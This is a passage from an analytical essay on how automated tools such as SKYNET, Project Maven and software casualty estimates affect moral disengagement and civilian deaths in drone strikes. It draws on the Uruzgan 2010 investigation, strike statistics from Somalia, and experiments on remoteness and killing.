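These advantages depend on superiors sometimes refusing approval and on auditors being able to see the files. If the threshold is secret and requests above it are approved automatically, it gives officers an excuse without benefiting the public.

### What automating the estimate would change

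Software already does some of the arithmetic. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff authorised two automated tools but insisted that the method also work by hand. The change is larger when software also supplies the inputs, especially the number of people in the building.

In Gaza, the army similarly relied on what Nukta, reporting the New York Times findings, calls a "crude statistical model". Officers told +972 that software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half had left, a house with ten residents was counted as having five.

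Such a model can be right on average and still allow strikes that the limit should rule out. Suppose two houses each held 24 people before the war, and everyone has since left one of them while the other is still full. The model correctly estimates that half the residents have left, and assigns 12 people to each house. The total is right, but both houses fall under a limit of 20, including the one that still holds 24 people. That house would hold even more if the family had taken in displaced relatives.

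Analysts working by hand also make such mistakes, but theirs vary from analyst to analyst, while software repeats the same mistake in all 1,000 files. Software also removes the time spent filling in worksheets, so more strikes would pass in a day under the same limit.

On the other hand, a systematic mistake is easier to find and correct. Defense Daily reports a proposal to recalibrate the American model against the results of actual strikes. Better estimates wouldn't necessarily mean fewer deaths. Fewer strikes would fall within the limit where the model had underestimated deaths, but commanders would be free to carry out more where it had overestimated them.

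The effect on the officer depends mostly on what he sees. At present, staff who present an estimate have to tell the commander about its assumptions and uncertainties, and he can question them. If software makes the estimate, compares it with the limit and displays only "Low", he can displace responsibility onto both the rule and the machine without learning how many people the strike may kill. The same software could show him a range instead of one figure, and the date when someone last observed the house. It could also easily add up the expected deaths from all the strikes approved so far, but someone has to ask for that total.

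## From 2008: strikes on people known only by their data

A casualty estimate rests on the assumption that the target is not a civilian. In a *signature strike*, staff attack unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern linked to militants. According to press reports, the CIA began such strikes in Pakistan in 2008, after President George W. Bush relaxed its rules. MERIP's *Anatomy of the US Targeted Killing Policy* (2012) contrasts signature strikes with "personality strikes" on known individuals.

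### From a phone to a suspect

Analysts look for these patterns by studying people's routines from a distance, which they call pattern-of-life analysis. Much of the material is metadata, such as a mobile network's records of which mast a phone is using, which numbers it calls and for how long. An analyst can search these records for millions of phones without listening to a conversation. Drones add video of who gets into which car and where it stops.

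After a few weeks, the analyst may know where a phone is kept at night, which roads it travels and which other phones are often near it. She compares this routine with those of people she already believes to be militants. A match makes the owner a suspect, but a smuggler, a travelling doctor or a man with relatives in two towns might make the same journeys. To judge how suspicious the match is, she would need to know how many people who aren't militants travel like that.

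An aircraft can locate a phone, but its crew must assume that the suspect is holding it, although people lend, sell and share their phones. Bandura quotes a former drone operator: "We're not going after people – we are going after their cell phones". Even a personality strike can hit the wrong person if the known militant has given his phone away. In a signature strike, the phone's usual owner may also have nothing to do with militants.

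### Counting the dead as enemies

According to ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama’s Standard on Drone Strike Deaths*, officials told The New York Times that the Obama administration counted every man of military age who died in a drone strike zone as a combatant, unless intelligence later proved him innocent. The newspaper, which reported this in May 2012, said this method allowed John Brennan, the president's counterterrorism adviser, to assert in June 2011 that the strikes had not caused "a single collateral death" in almost a year.

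Some CIA officials disliked the method. The Intercept (2014) repeats one official's complaint: "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are." Other officials defended the method to The New York Times as simple logic, since people found with a senior al-Qaeda operative are probably up to no good. That may often be true, but a signature strike doesn't require a known operative to be present.

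Suppose a strike kills seven men, two of them militants. Under the reported method, the record lists seven dead enemies and no civilians, so the pattern that led to the strike appears to have identified all seven correctly. An officer who consults the record in good faith will trust the pattern more than he should. In Bandura's terms, this is distortion of consequences, though the officer doesn't have to distort anything himself.

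The label has no legal force. *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025) explains that calling civilians combatants doesn't change their status. The label is also imprecise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* notes that military doctrine doesn't define "military-age male", and that in parts of Afghanistan soldiers could require a biometric scan of any "fighting-age" male between 15 and 70.

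### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

An American strike in the Afghan province of Uruzgan provides unusually good evidence of how such labels work, because the army released an investigation of about 2,000 pages, including a transcript of what the drone crew said. The Americans didn't know who was in the vehicles they attacked, and inferred it from how the vehicles and the people in them behaved. No algorithm chose the target, and the attack wasn't a signature strike in the CIA's sense, because the commander ordered it as self-defence.

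Before dawn, a dozen American special forces soldiers and about 30 Afghan troops landed near the village of Khod to look for a Taliban explosives factory. They intercepted radio calls for fighters to gather and attack them. A few miles north, an aircraft crew spotted three vehicles heading towards the village. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* describes the passengers as shopkeepers, students, people seeking medical treatment and families visiting relatives, with as many as four children under six. They were Hazaras, a people the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together in the dark for safety.

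Holder (2021) follows the transcript closely in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*. At 4:55 the soldier directing aircraft from the ground radioed that "those vehicles are bad" and that his side would have to work on getting enough evidence to attack. The only link between the vehicles and the intercepted calls was that the vehicles were in the area. A Predator drone crew in Nevada then took over watching the vehicles. Analysts in Florida, known as screeners, saw the same video and sent the crew typed messages.

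The crew at first called the passengers "guys" and "individuals". *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory on Geographical Imaginations, dates the change in language to 5:34, when the screeners reported a possible weapon on a "MAM", a military-aged male. Within minutes they also reported a child. The camera operator swore and asked where. The pilot asked why the screener hadn't said "possible child", and why the screeners were so quick to report children but not rifles. He told the soldiers there were "possible children", although the typed messages, as a sergeant later read them to investigators, did not qualify the reports of children that way.

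The crew took other sights as evidence of hostility too. They took cold patches on the men's chests as a sign of weapons hidden under their clothes. When the passengers stopped to pray, someone on the crew said that this was what the Taliban do. The pilot reported a scuffle as "potential use of human shields". Later the vehicles turned west, and the screeners wrote that they were "too far away from blue forces [the Americans and their allies] to be flanking", but nobody passed this on to the soldiers.

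At 7:38 the pilot reported 21 military-aged males (MAMs), no females and two possible children. The controller on the ground asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed about twelve, and the pilot called them "potential adolescents". The screeners agreed, then reduced the count to one. By 7:40 the controller was saying that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was "just as dangerous". He also radioed that his commander had positively identified an enemy force, partly from "the demographics of the individuals", which meant that the number of MAMs now counted as evidence against the people in the vehicles.

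At about 8:46, two helicopters destroyed the vehicles, which were by then much farther from the soldiers than at the start. The Americans counted 15 or 16 dead, while village elders counted 23, including boys aged three and four. Nobody found any weapons. Staff nevertheless reported the dead men as enemy killed in action, according to the investigation's finding quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Drones and the ‘propensity to kinetic action’* (2012). U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports that McChrystal, still the American commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

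### How much the labels mattered

The change from "child" to "adolescent" probably affected the outcome. According to Drone Wars UK, the Predator crew didn't mention adolescents when they handed the target over to the helicopter pilots, who testified that they would have waited for a superior's clearance if they had known about them. *Collateral Kids*, an article on targeting law, finds that military practice gives children's lives extra weight because people presume they are vulnerable, innocent and without agency. An adolescent "with a weapon" gets little of that protection, although the report the controller was answering hadn't said the child was armed.

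Timothy McHale, the general who led the investigation, concluded that the term "MAM" "implies that all adult males are combatants". He recommended banning it, and McChrystal agreed. But the journalist Nick Turse found in 2013 that it was still in use.

But the controller had called the vehicles "bad" almost 40 minutes before the crew began to say "MAM", so the term can't have created the suspicion. The screeners also used "MAM", but still saw children and doubted that the vehicles were attacking. A military lawyer in Kandahar, who began watching the video shortly after eight, saw no sign of hostile intent. He reasoned that anyone recognisable as a child in such a poor picture must be fairly young. His superiors decided to have other helicopters stop and search the vehicles, but the commander on the ground didn't know this when he ordered the strike.

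Holder thinks the soldiers and the crew had settled on a strike and were looking for whatever the rules required to make it lawful. In his view, they really doubted the screeners' reports of children, rather than lying about them, yet believed in weapons nobody could see. The labels made this easier because each was vague enough to fit what they already believed. The controller thought a "military-age male" could be as young as 13 because he had fought beside Afghan teenagers.

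Much of this was error rather than moral disengagement. The pilot told investigators that treating the vehicles as a possible attack was "the most conservative call" because it kept the soldiers safe. If he sincerely believed that, he was following his own standards. Before anyone had died, the crew discussed what they could do with children present, and the camera operator said that waiting for the men to fire first "essentially puts any possible civilian casualties on the enemy". This remark fits Bandura's theory better, as an example of attribution of blame.

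Mistakes of this kind continued. In April 2018, a strike in Somalia killed a woman and a child after staff mistook the woman for a man, according to a military inquiry published by The Intercept (2023).

### Seven couriers among 55 million phones

The Americans in Uruzgan watched three vehicles for about four hours. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, was meanwhile trying to find suspects among all the phones in Pakistan. The NSA's *SKYNET* slides, which journalists published in 2015, describe a search for al-Qaeda couriers. The agency's analysts had identified seven phones they believed couriers used, and had records of about 55 million phones that had been seen in Pakistan and hadn't left the region.

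The analysts gave the software data from seven couriers' phones and from 100,000 phones chosen at random, whose owners they assumed to be innocent. The software learned to separate the two groups by features such as how many different phone masts a handset had used, because couriers travel more than most people. The analysts held back one courier's phone at a time and tested whether software trained on the other six could find it.

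When the analysts set the software to find half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones. With 55 million phones, even this low rate meant 99,000 false matches. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives the same figure. The analysts then added more examples to the training data and reduced the rate to 0.008 per cent, or about 4,400 phones.

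How much a flag means depends on how many couriers there are. Suppose there were 1,000, which is an invented and probably generous figure:

| False-alarm rate | Innocent phones flagged | Couriers' phones flagged | Share of flagged phones that are couriers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 500 | 10% |

With the first version, about 199 of every 200 flagged phones would belong to people who were not couriers. An officer who hears that the false-alarm rate is 0.18 per cent could easily conclude that a flagged person is 99.82 per cent certain to be a courier. This mistake, called base-rate neglect, ignores how rare couriers are. If there were only 100 couriers, even the improved version would flag about 90 phones for each one that belonged to a courier.

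These are phones, and the number of people may differ because one person may own several and a family may share one. The improved figure is also shaky. In a sample of 100,000 phones, 0.008 per cent is only eight. The analysts had found the extra training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so the software partly learned what they already found suspicious.

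The software also ranked the flagged phones, so the analysts didn't have to treat them all alike. Six of the top 100 were phones the agency was already monitoring, 46 times as many as chance would produce. The ranking could be very useful for deciding whom to investigate next. But journalists reported that one of the high scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden and denied belonging to al-Qaeda. A reporter who travels to meet militants may use his phone much as a courier does.

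No public evidence shows that a SKYNET score led to a strike. The slides don't mention strikes, and the NSA called the results preliminary. The agency also had reason to follow couriers instead of killing them, since they might lead to al-Qaeda's leaders. Benton's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarises a 2016 article that linked the programme to deaths, partly because a former director of the NSA and the CIA had said "we kill people based on metadata", though he was talking about metadata in general. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people* concludes "probably not".

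### An animal, an object or a stranger

In 2006 the psychologist Nick Haslam distinguished two kinds of dehumanization. In the animal-like kind, people see others as lacking what separates humans from animals, such as self-control, refinement and reason. In the object-like kind, they see others as machines or things, without warmth, emotion or individuality.

Reducing a suspected courier to phone records looks more like object-like dehumanization, since the records contain nothing about whom he loves or what he fears. It isn't the animal-like kind, because a courier is supposed to be disciplined and secretive. But an analyst who doesn't know his loves and fears hasn't denied that he has them. She may just not know who he is, like a doctor reading an anonymous blood test.

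Giving the analyst the missing facts could show whether she was ignorant or was treating the man as an object. If she learns that the phone belongs to a travelling doctor and removes it from the list, she was ignorant, but if she leaves it there because the score is still high, she is treating him as an object. The helicopter pilots at Uruzgan were ignorant by this test, if their testimony is true. The Predator crew are harder to classify because they received the facts and disputed them. An analyst who could find out who a man is but avoids doing so for fear of losing a target is not merely ignorant, and her behaviour is closer to distortion of consequences.

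Dehumanization may also matter less than Bandura supposed. In five studies reported in 2017, Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham found that dehumanizing descriptions made participants more willing to harm a stranger for money, but not to harm a stranger for having behaved immorally. People who thought victims were less able to think and feel were more supportive of drone strikes that killed civilians, but not of strikes that killed terrorists. The researchers propose that people who harm someone because they think it is right want a victim who can deserve blame and understand the punishment.

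If this applies to officers, dehumanization would do little to make them readier to kill a man they believe is a terrorist, since they already think killing him is right. It would do more to make them readier to kill the people beside him, who have done nothing and would die as a side effect. The participants only imagined causing harm or gave opinions about it, so the result may not apply to officers. Utych found that a text dehumanizing terrorists increased support for military intervention. The two findings may be compatible, because interventions kill bystanders too.

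Harriet Over doubts the concept of dehumanization. In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021), she points out that people also compare groups they like to animals, and that propaganda calling a group vermin usually also calls its members traitors and criminals, which only humans can be. The Uruzgan strike supports her argument, because the crew mistook the passengers for enemies who were hiding weapons, using human shields and planning a flanking attack, all of which would take a great deal of human cunning.

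Watching someone for a long time can also make him more human to the watcher. Bandura reports that video close-ups of dead women and children haunted drone operators, some of whom suffered lasting distress. The effect probably depends on what the watcher is looking for. In Kelman's terms, a man who walks his daughter to school every morning has both an identity and a community, but an analyst building a pattern of life may record the same walk as a regular movement with a known associate. At Uruzgan, nearly four hours of watching didn't help, and seeing people pray made the crew more certain that they were Taliban.

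### What a score adds

The Uruzgan strike required only a suspicion, a camera and imprecise language. Software that scores people makes it possible to suspect far more of them. One drone crew working day and night would need 45 years to watch the holder of each of SKYNET's 99,000 falsely flagged phones for four hours, as long as the Predator crew watched the vehicles. It would need two years for the 4,400 phones. Staff therefore have to watch fewer people or watch each for less time.

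A ranking helps them decide where to start, but it has a top 100 even if there are no couriers in the country. The score shows that one phone looks more like a courier's than another, but an officer may read it as the probability that the phone's owner is a courier. If his superiors want more targets, they can lower the cutoff without learning anything new about anyone. According to Israeli officers, Lavender later gave people scores of this kind.

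Scores could also have helped at Uruzgan. Software that reported "child, 70 per cent" and "rifle, 20 per cent" straight to the commander would have applied the same standard to both, and the pilot couldn't have altered the message. But it would have needed video of the passengers. A score based on phone records doesn't require anyone to look at the phone's owner or the people around him. The screeners in Florida could report a child because they were watching the vehicles, but an officer who approves a strike from a ranked list may have nobody watching the target.

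## 2010 to 2019: precision as a reason to strike more often

At Uruzgan, the helicopter crews hit the vehicles they aimed at and killed people who had threatened nobody, a mistake that accurate weapons couldn't prevent. The same year, the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armed forces had a moral duty to use drones, and other writers defended drones because they seemed to spare civilians. Critics replied that officials find it easier to order the next strike when each one looks humane. Makers of targeting software now also promise greater precision, so the same dispute applies to AI.

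### The case for precise weapons

Strawser, who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, began with what commanders owe their own troops. *Killing from a Safe Distance* quotes his "principle of unnecessary risk". Under this principle, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that doesn't violate justice, make the world worse, or expose that person to lethal danger, unless the danger helps in a way that safer means can't. An officer who has a robot that can defuse a bomb should therefore not send a soldier to do it by hand. Likewise, if a drone can carry out a justified strike as well as a crewed aircraft can, it is wrong to send a pilot.

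In 2012 Strawser added that drones could be better for civilians if they were more accurate. But Crooked Timber's *Philosophy, drone strikes, and conditional arguments* (2012) quotes him as calling his claim "entirely conditional" on a just mission. If American policy was unjust, using drones for it was wrong, even if another weapon would have done more harm. According to the blog The Other Side of History, he also rejected weapons that operate without a human in the loop. Decision-support software leaves approval to a person, so his argument could extend to such software if it made strikes more accurate.

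Kenneth Anderson, an American law professor who had helped lead the campaign against land mines, made the case for civilians more directly. Anderson (2011), in *A Tension Between Efficiencies of Jus in Bello and Jus Ad Bellum*, pointed out that a drone can watch for a long time before attacking. A team on the ground may feel it has to act at a bad moment because it might not get another chance, whereas a drone operator in no danger can wait until the children leave. Lawyers elsewhere can watch the same video. Anderson assumed that drones harmed fewer civilians than the alternatives, but admitted he had no firm evidence.

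*The Case for Drones* (Anderson, 2013), an essay in *Commentary*, repeated the defence for conservative readers, particularly Republican members of Congress. According to its abstract, Anderson opposed exposing soldiers, and implicitly civilians, to avoidable danger in order to make governments slower to use force. His position implies that it would be immoral for a government not to develop such weapons, because refusing would leave people in danger it could have removed.

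### Can force be too easy to use?

Anderson was answering critics who said that drones make force "too easy" because they cost little and put no American at risk. He called this objection incoherent. Saying that a country uses too much force requires knowing the right amount, and he thought no common measure could establish it, since the two sides in a war disagree about what is worth fighting for. He also thought the number of strikes was the wrong thing to count, because many small strikes might replace a large war, though he wrote that whether they do is an empirical question.

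Anderson is right that nobody can state the correct number of strikes, but people can still judge whether a particular strike was worth the deaths. His point about large wars applies only where a large war was the alternative. If the government would otherwise have done nothing, each extra strike adds to the harm, and the question is what it achieved.

The philosopher Michael Walzer accepted that drones are subject to the same moral rules as other weapons. In *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, he warned that low military and political risks tempt governments to use drones more and to relax the rules. He thought American presidents had already relaxed them without public debate. *The legal and ethical implications of drone warfare* places more importance on policy than on the aircraft, because the Obama administration claimed a right to strike al-Qaeda and its allies wherever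 they were, and a later government could keep that policy while using a different weapon.

Strawser and these critics are partly answering different questions, since he asks which weapon a commander should use for a mission that is already justified, and they ask whether having the weapon changes which missions people consider justified. Both could be right, because a drone may be the best weapon for every strike while its availability leads to strikes that nobody should have ordered.

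### Precision as justification and comparison

In 2011, the political scientist Maja Zehfuss argued that talk of precision helps Western countries present their wars as ethical. The historian Samuel Moyn argued in *Humane* (2021) that Americans' concern with fighting humanely had drawn attention away from whether to fight at all and made endless war easier to accept. In Bandura's terms, both describe moral justification, with sparing civilians as the worthy purpose.

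Precision also makes advantageous comparison easier. In *Killer Drones, Legal Ethics, and the Inconvenient Referent*, Ramazani argues that the Obama administration used the logic of the lesser evil to justify and normalize drone strikes. A drone strike looks mild next to an invasion or a heavy bomb. The comparison is fair if the government would otherwise have dropped the heavy bomb, but misleading if it would have left the target alone.

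In August 2021, an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it an "honest mistake", and its spokesman claimed that no other country's armed forces tried as hard to protect civilians. In *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, Talbert and Wolfendale argue that such statements encourage people to infer that if the weapon is precise and the military is careful, staff must have done everything they reasonably could, so the deaths were unavoidable and nobody should feel guilty.

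Talbert and Wolfendale reject the inference partly because Neta Crawford found that civilian deaths in American wars rose and fell when the rules of engagement changed. If commanders can reduce deaths by changing the rules, many deaths are avoidable. They also deny that ignorance always excuses people, since someone may fail to notice a danger because he cares too little about those he puts at risk. They still need evidence of that lack of care in each case, because careful people also make mistakes.

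Some defenders of drones justified strikes by pointing to the enemy's conduct. Etzioni (2010), in *UAS*, wrote that people who abuse their civilian status are a main reason for drone strikes. Anderson similarly described drones as a technical answer to enemies who illegally hide among civilians. These claims about the enemy may be true, but they become attribution of blame if an officer uses them as a reason to stop caring about the civilians the enemy hides among. Greater precision does not strengthen this excuse and might weaken it, because an officer with an accurate weapon has less reason to say that the enemy left him no choice.

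### Hitting a point and choosing it

Engineers describe a weapon's accuracy by its *circular error probable*, the radius of the circle around the aimpoint in which half of the weapons land. Zehfuss pointed out that the other half land outside it. The figure also contains no information about who is at the aimpoint. The bombs that failed to kill Iraqi leaders in 2003 were accurate enough to hit the places staff chose, but the leaders weren't there.

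The April 2018 strike in Somalia shows the same problem. Staff mistook a woman, Luul, for a man. *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims* (The Nation) describes how the crew fired a second missile after the first, killing Luul and her daughter Mariam. A military inquiry found that staff had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023). Better aim would only have made the two deaths more certain. The same may be true of the American missile that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school had once stood inside a military compound.

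In a hypothetical campaign, staff choose the wrong vehicle in one strike out of ten, and each of those strikes kills the five civilians inside. Each of the other nine strikes kills one bystander. A hundred strikes then kill 50 civilians in wrong vehicles and 90 bystanders. A new missile that never hurts anyone outside the vehicle would save the 90 bystanders, but the 50 civilians in the wrong vehicles would still die.

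### Strikes multiplied by deaths per strike

The effect of the new missile on the whole campaign also depends on how often the air force uses it:

total civilian deaths = number of strikes × civilian deaths per strike

This identity is true by definition. In the invented campaign, the missile reduces deaths per strike from 1.4 to 0.5. If the air force still carries out 100 strikes, the total falls from 140 to 50. If it carries out 300, the total is 150, ten more than before. The total would return to its old level at 280 strikes.

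Real campaigns have grown by more than that. Brookings' *Why Drones Work*, a defence of the American programme, counts fewer than 50 drone strikes under George W. Bush and more than 400 in Obama's first four years. With at least eight times as many strikes, total deaths could fall only if deaths per strike fell by more than seven-eighths.

Lower harm per strike can lead to more strikes. Suppose an officer needs a superior's approval for any strike expected to cause more than 20 civilian casualties, and a smaller missile reduces the estimate for a house from 25 to 15. He can now approve the strike himself. He may also be willing, after honest reflection, to kill 15 people when he would have refused to kill 25. His moral standard hasn't changed, so this isn't moral disengagement, but people will die in a strike that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

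The extra strikes may have prevented attacks that would have killed more people, so a higher death toll doesn't prove that they were wrong. But an official who defends a campaign by its low number of deaths per strike leaves out the number of strikes, which also affects the total harm.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017. Contractors trained computer-vision software on drone video to detect vehicles, people and other objects that analysts might miss. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against helping the military find targets. Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it and supplied the Maven Smart System, which shows data from drones, radar and satellites on one screen.

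Supporters of such software argue that it protects civilians, because a tired analyst may overlook a child at the edge of the picture, while a program that never tires might not. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new emphasis on civilian protection. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO* (2026), its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March 2026 that America can now target "more precisely, more accurately, more quickly". Greater precision and accuracy could reduce deaths per strike, but greater speed could increase the number of strikes.

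Military officials have stressed speed. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of Central Command: "The benefit that you get from algorithms is speed". It reports an admiral's claim that a 20-person team using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Moore also said that her command had "more opportunities to target", according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Israeli officers have described how quickly the Gospel produced targets.

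Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), citing the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that Maven's first models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the software on drone footage from there.

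Even a correct detection can lead to the deaths of civilians. In 2019, American soldiers raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost his right arm. The American military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but the detection led to an attack on civilians.

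### Somalia before and after December 2017

Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017. Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Airwars had been recording alleged American strikes there since 2007, so it could compare the two years before Maven with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures that Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026. The last column and the deaths per strike come from dividing those figures.

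| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least about 1.4 times |

If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians instead of 79. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the rest. Deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep the total at 25.

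In Somalia, both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike rose, so this is not a case of more strikes cancelling out a fall in deaths per strike. The last row of the table suggests why deaths per strike rose. The share of strikes that hurt civilians grew by about as much, so those strikes probably didn't become deadlier on average. Worse target identification or more strikes near civilians would explain this better than larger bombs would. But the figures are minimums, and the fractions are too rough to be sure.

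### Why the figures can't isolate the software

In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike wouldn't harm civilians. A retired brigadier general told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for choosing whom to attack "changed dramatically". Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes, and the military used contractors more. Amnesty International concluded that the looser rules had allowed fatal mistakes and misidentification, according to another report by The Intercept (2019).

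Looser rules alone could explain both increases. Officers may carry out more strikes when they need less evidence, and some of the added strikes will be on people they would previously have left alone. The number of strikes was already rising in April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived, and those months fall in the "before" period, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret. If Airwars had divided the strikes at March 2017, the same method would have shown the effect of the rules with some Maven strikes mixed in.

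The count of strikes is also uncertain. Airwars records both strikes that the United States has declared and strikes that local sources attribute to it. According to an analysis on Hiiraan Online, American strikes probably appeared to rise from 20 in 2022 to 47 in 2023 because people attributed other forces' strikes to the United States. Similar errors after 2017 could exaggerate the increase in American strikes, and also the civilian deaths from them if the misattributed strikes killed civilians.

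Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven, and the military may not know either. In February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Moore said that Maven had helped to identify them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars asked about his death, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that staff had used AI, but later said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

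If the military recorded Maven's role in each strike, researchers could compare strikes with and without it under the same rules, in the same month and against similar targets. Better still, commanders could introduce the software at some bases before others, in random order. If deaths per strike rose equally at bases with and without it, the software probably wasn't the cause.

Official information has instead become scarcer. *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports 124 American strikes in Somalia in 2025, about twice the previous record of 63, set in 2019. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports another 106 by 3 December 2026, and says that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The command still announces strikes, so outsiders can count them to get the first number in the identity,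 but they need Airwars or local witnesses for the second.

### Evidence that harm has fallen

The best evidence that drones reduce civilian deaths comes from Pakistan, where civilian deaths per strike fell sharply between 2009 and 2013, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation. But the CIA used drones throughout, so a switch from crewed aircraft can't explain the fall. Smaller missiles, better intelligence and stricter rules may all have contributed.

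Shabibi found no comparable evidence for Maven. Maven may still have helped, because deaths per strike in Somalia might have risen further under the looser rules without it. A Palantir spokesperson called the technology "critical" to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny cites no figures from the company to support this. The military could test the claim by running the software on videos of past strikes whose victims investigators have since identified, and checking whether it detects civilians the original analysts missed.

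### Did precision persuade anyone?

An expansion can follow speeches about precision without depending on them. To find out whether it did, we need to split the number of strikes into two parts:

total civilian deaths = files × share approved × deaths per approved strike

Faster software mainly increases the number of files officers review. Looser rules let them approve a larger share, and probably increase deaths per strike too. Believing that strikes are precise could also lead officers to approve more, even if the rules and the files stayed the same. If approvals in Somalia jumped as soon as the rules changed, including among officers who had heard nothing about better technology, the claims of precision coincided with the expansion but didn't cause it. If the rules hadn't changed and officers approved more only after a briefing on the new software, the briefing probably persuaded them.

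An officer who approves a strike he had refused may have been persuaded rather than morally disengaged. If he refused it to protect the neighbours, a briefing that correctly shows the missile will spare them gives him a good reason to approve it. But if he refused because he didn't know who was in the car, and now approves because the missile will destroy only the car, its precision has let him ignore an objection that still stands. To look for such cases, researchers would need the files officers refused, with their reasons, as well as the ones they approved.

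## Since 2011: moral injury among drone crews

When an officer approves a drone strike, a crew has to carry it out, often from another continent. A pilot releases the missile, and a sensor operator in the next seat guides it with a laser and keeps the camera on the target. Critics have long suspected that these crews kill too easily. *Distance in War* (Campo, 2015) reports that the writer Laurie Calhoun compared killing by drone to shopping on Amazon. Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) reports that when the Pentagon introduced a medal for drone operators in 2013, troops called it the "Nintendo Medal".

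Nearly half of the drone operators in an Air Force survey reported high stress, according to *As Drone Use Surges, Pilots Report High Stress Levels* (Khan, 2011). People who feel nothing about killing shouldn't suffer from it, so the crews' distress looks like evidence against moral disengagement. The strength of this evidence depends on what distresses them.

### Ladybirds in the next room

In 2017 Abraham Rutchick and colleagues published an experiment on whether remoteness makes people kill more. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes the method. The researchers showed 317 students a fake machine that seemed to grind up ladybirds, gave each student ten of the insects in plastic capsules, and told them to kill at least two. Students who sat beside the machine chose to kill fewer ladybirds than students who worked it from another room over a video link. Whether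 the remote students believed the machine was in the same building or across the country made no significant difference. Rutchick's team concluded that feeling remote matters more than the number of miles.

Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* and analysed the results of 205 students. On a nine-point scale of negative feeling, the remote students averaged 5.06 and those beside the machine 5.91, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. The remote students killed an average of 4.96 insects beyond the required two, against 4.37 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). The 2017 experiment had found a clear difference in killing but not in feeling. Both differences went in the same direction in both experiments, so remoteness probably has modest effects on feeling and killing that a single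 experiment of this size can miss.

Katz and colleagues also looked for the reason. Remote students felt further from the insects, but the groups didn't differ reliably in how abstractly they thought about the task, how much they valued its benefits or how vivid they found it. Students who felt further away felt less bad, and those who felt less bad killed more. But the students answered these questions after they had finished, when those who had killed many ladybirds had a reason to say that it didn't bother them.

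In *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, Petras, ten Oever and Jansma (2016) recorded the brain activity of 30 people who watched figures in a virtual desert, either from two metres away or from above. Half the participants had to shoot the soldiers and spare the civilians, while the other half only had to detect the soldiers. Among the shooters, the view from above was associated with signs of lower attention and arousal. But distance had no effect specific to shooting on the signal the researchers had chosen to measure moral conflict, so the distant shooters may simply have been less alert.

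### Stress, PTSD and moral injury

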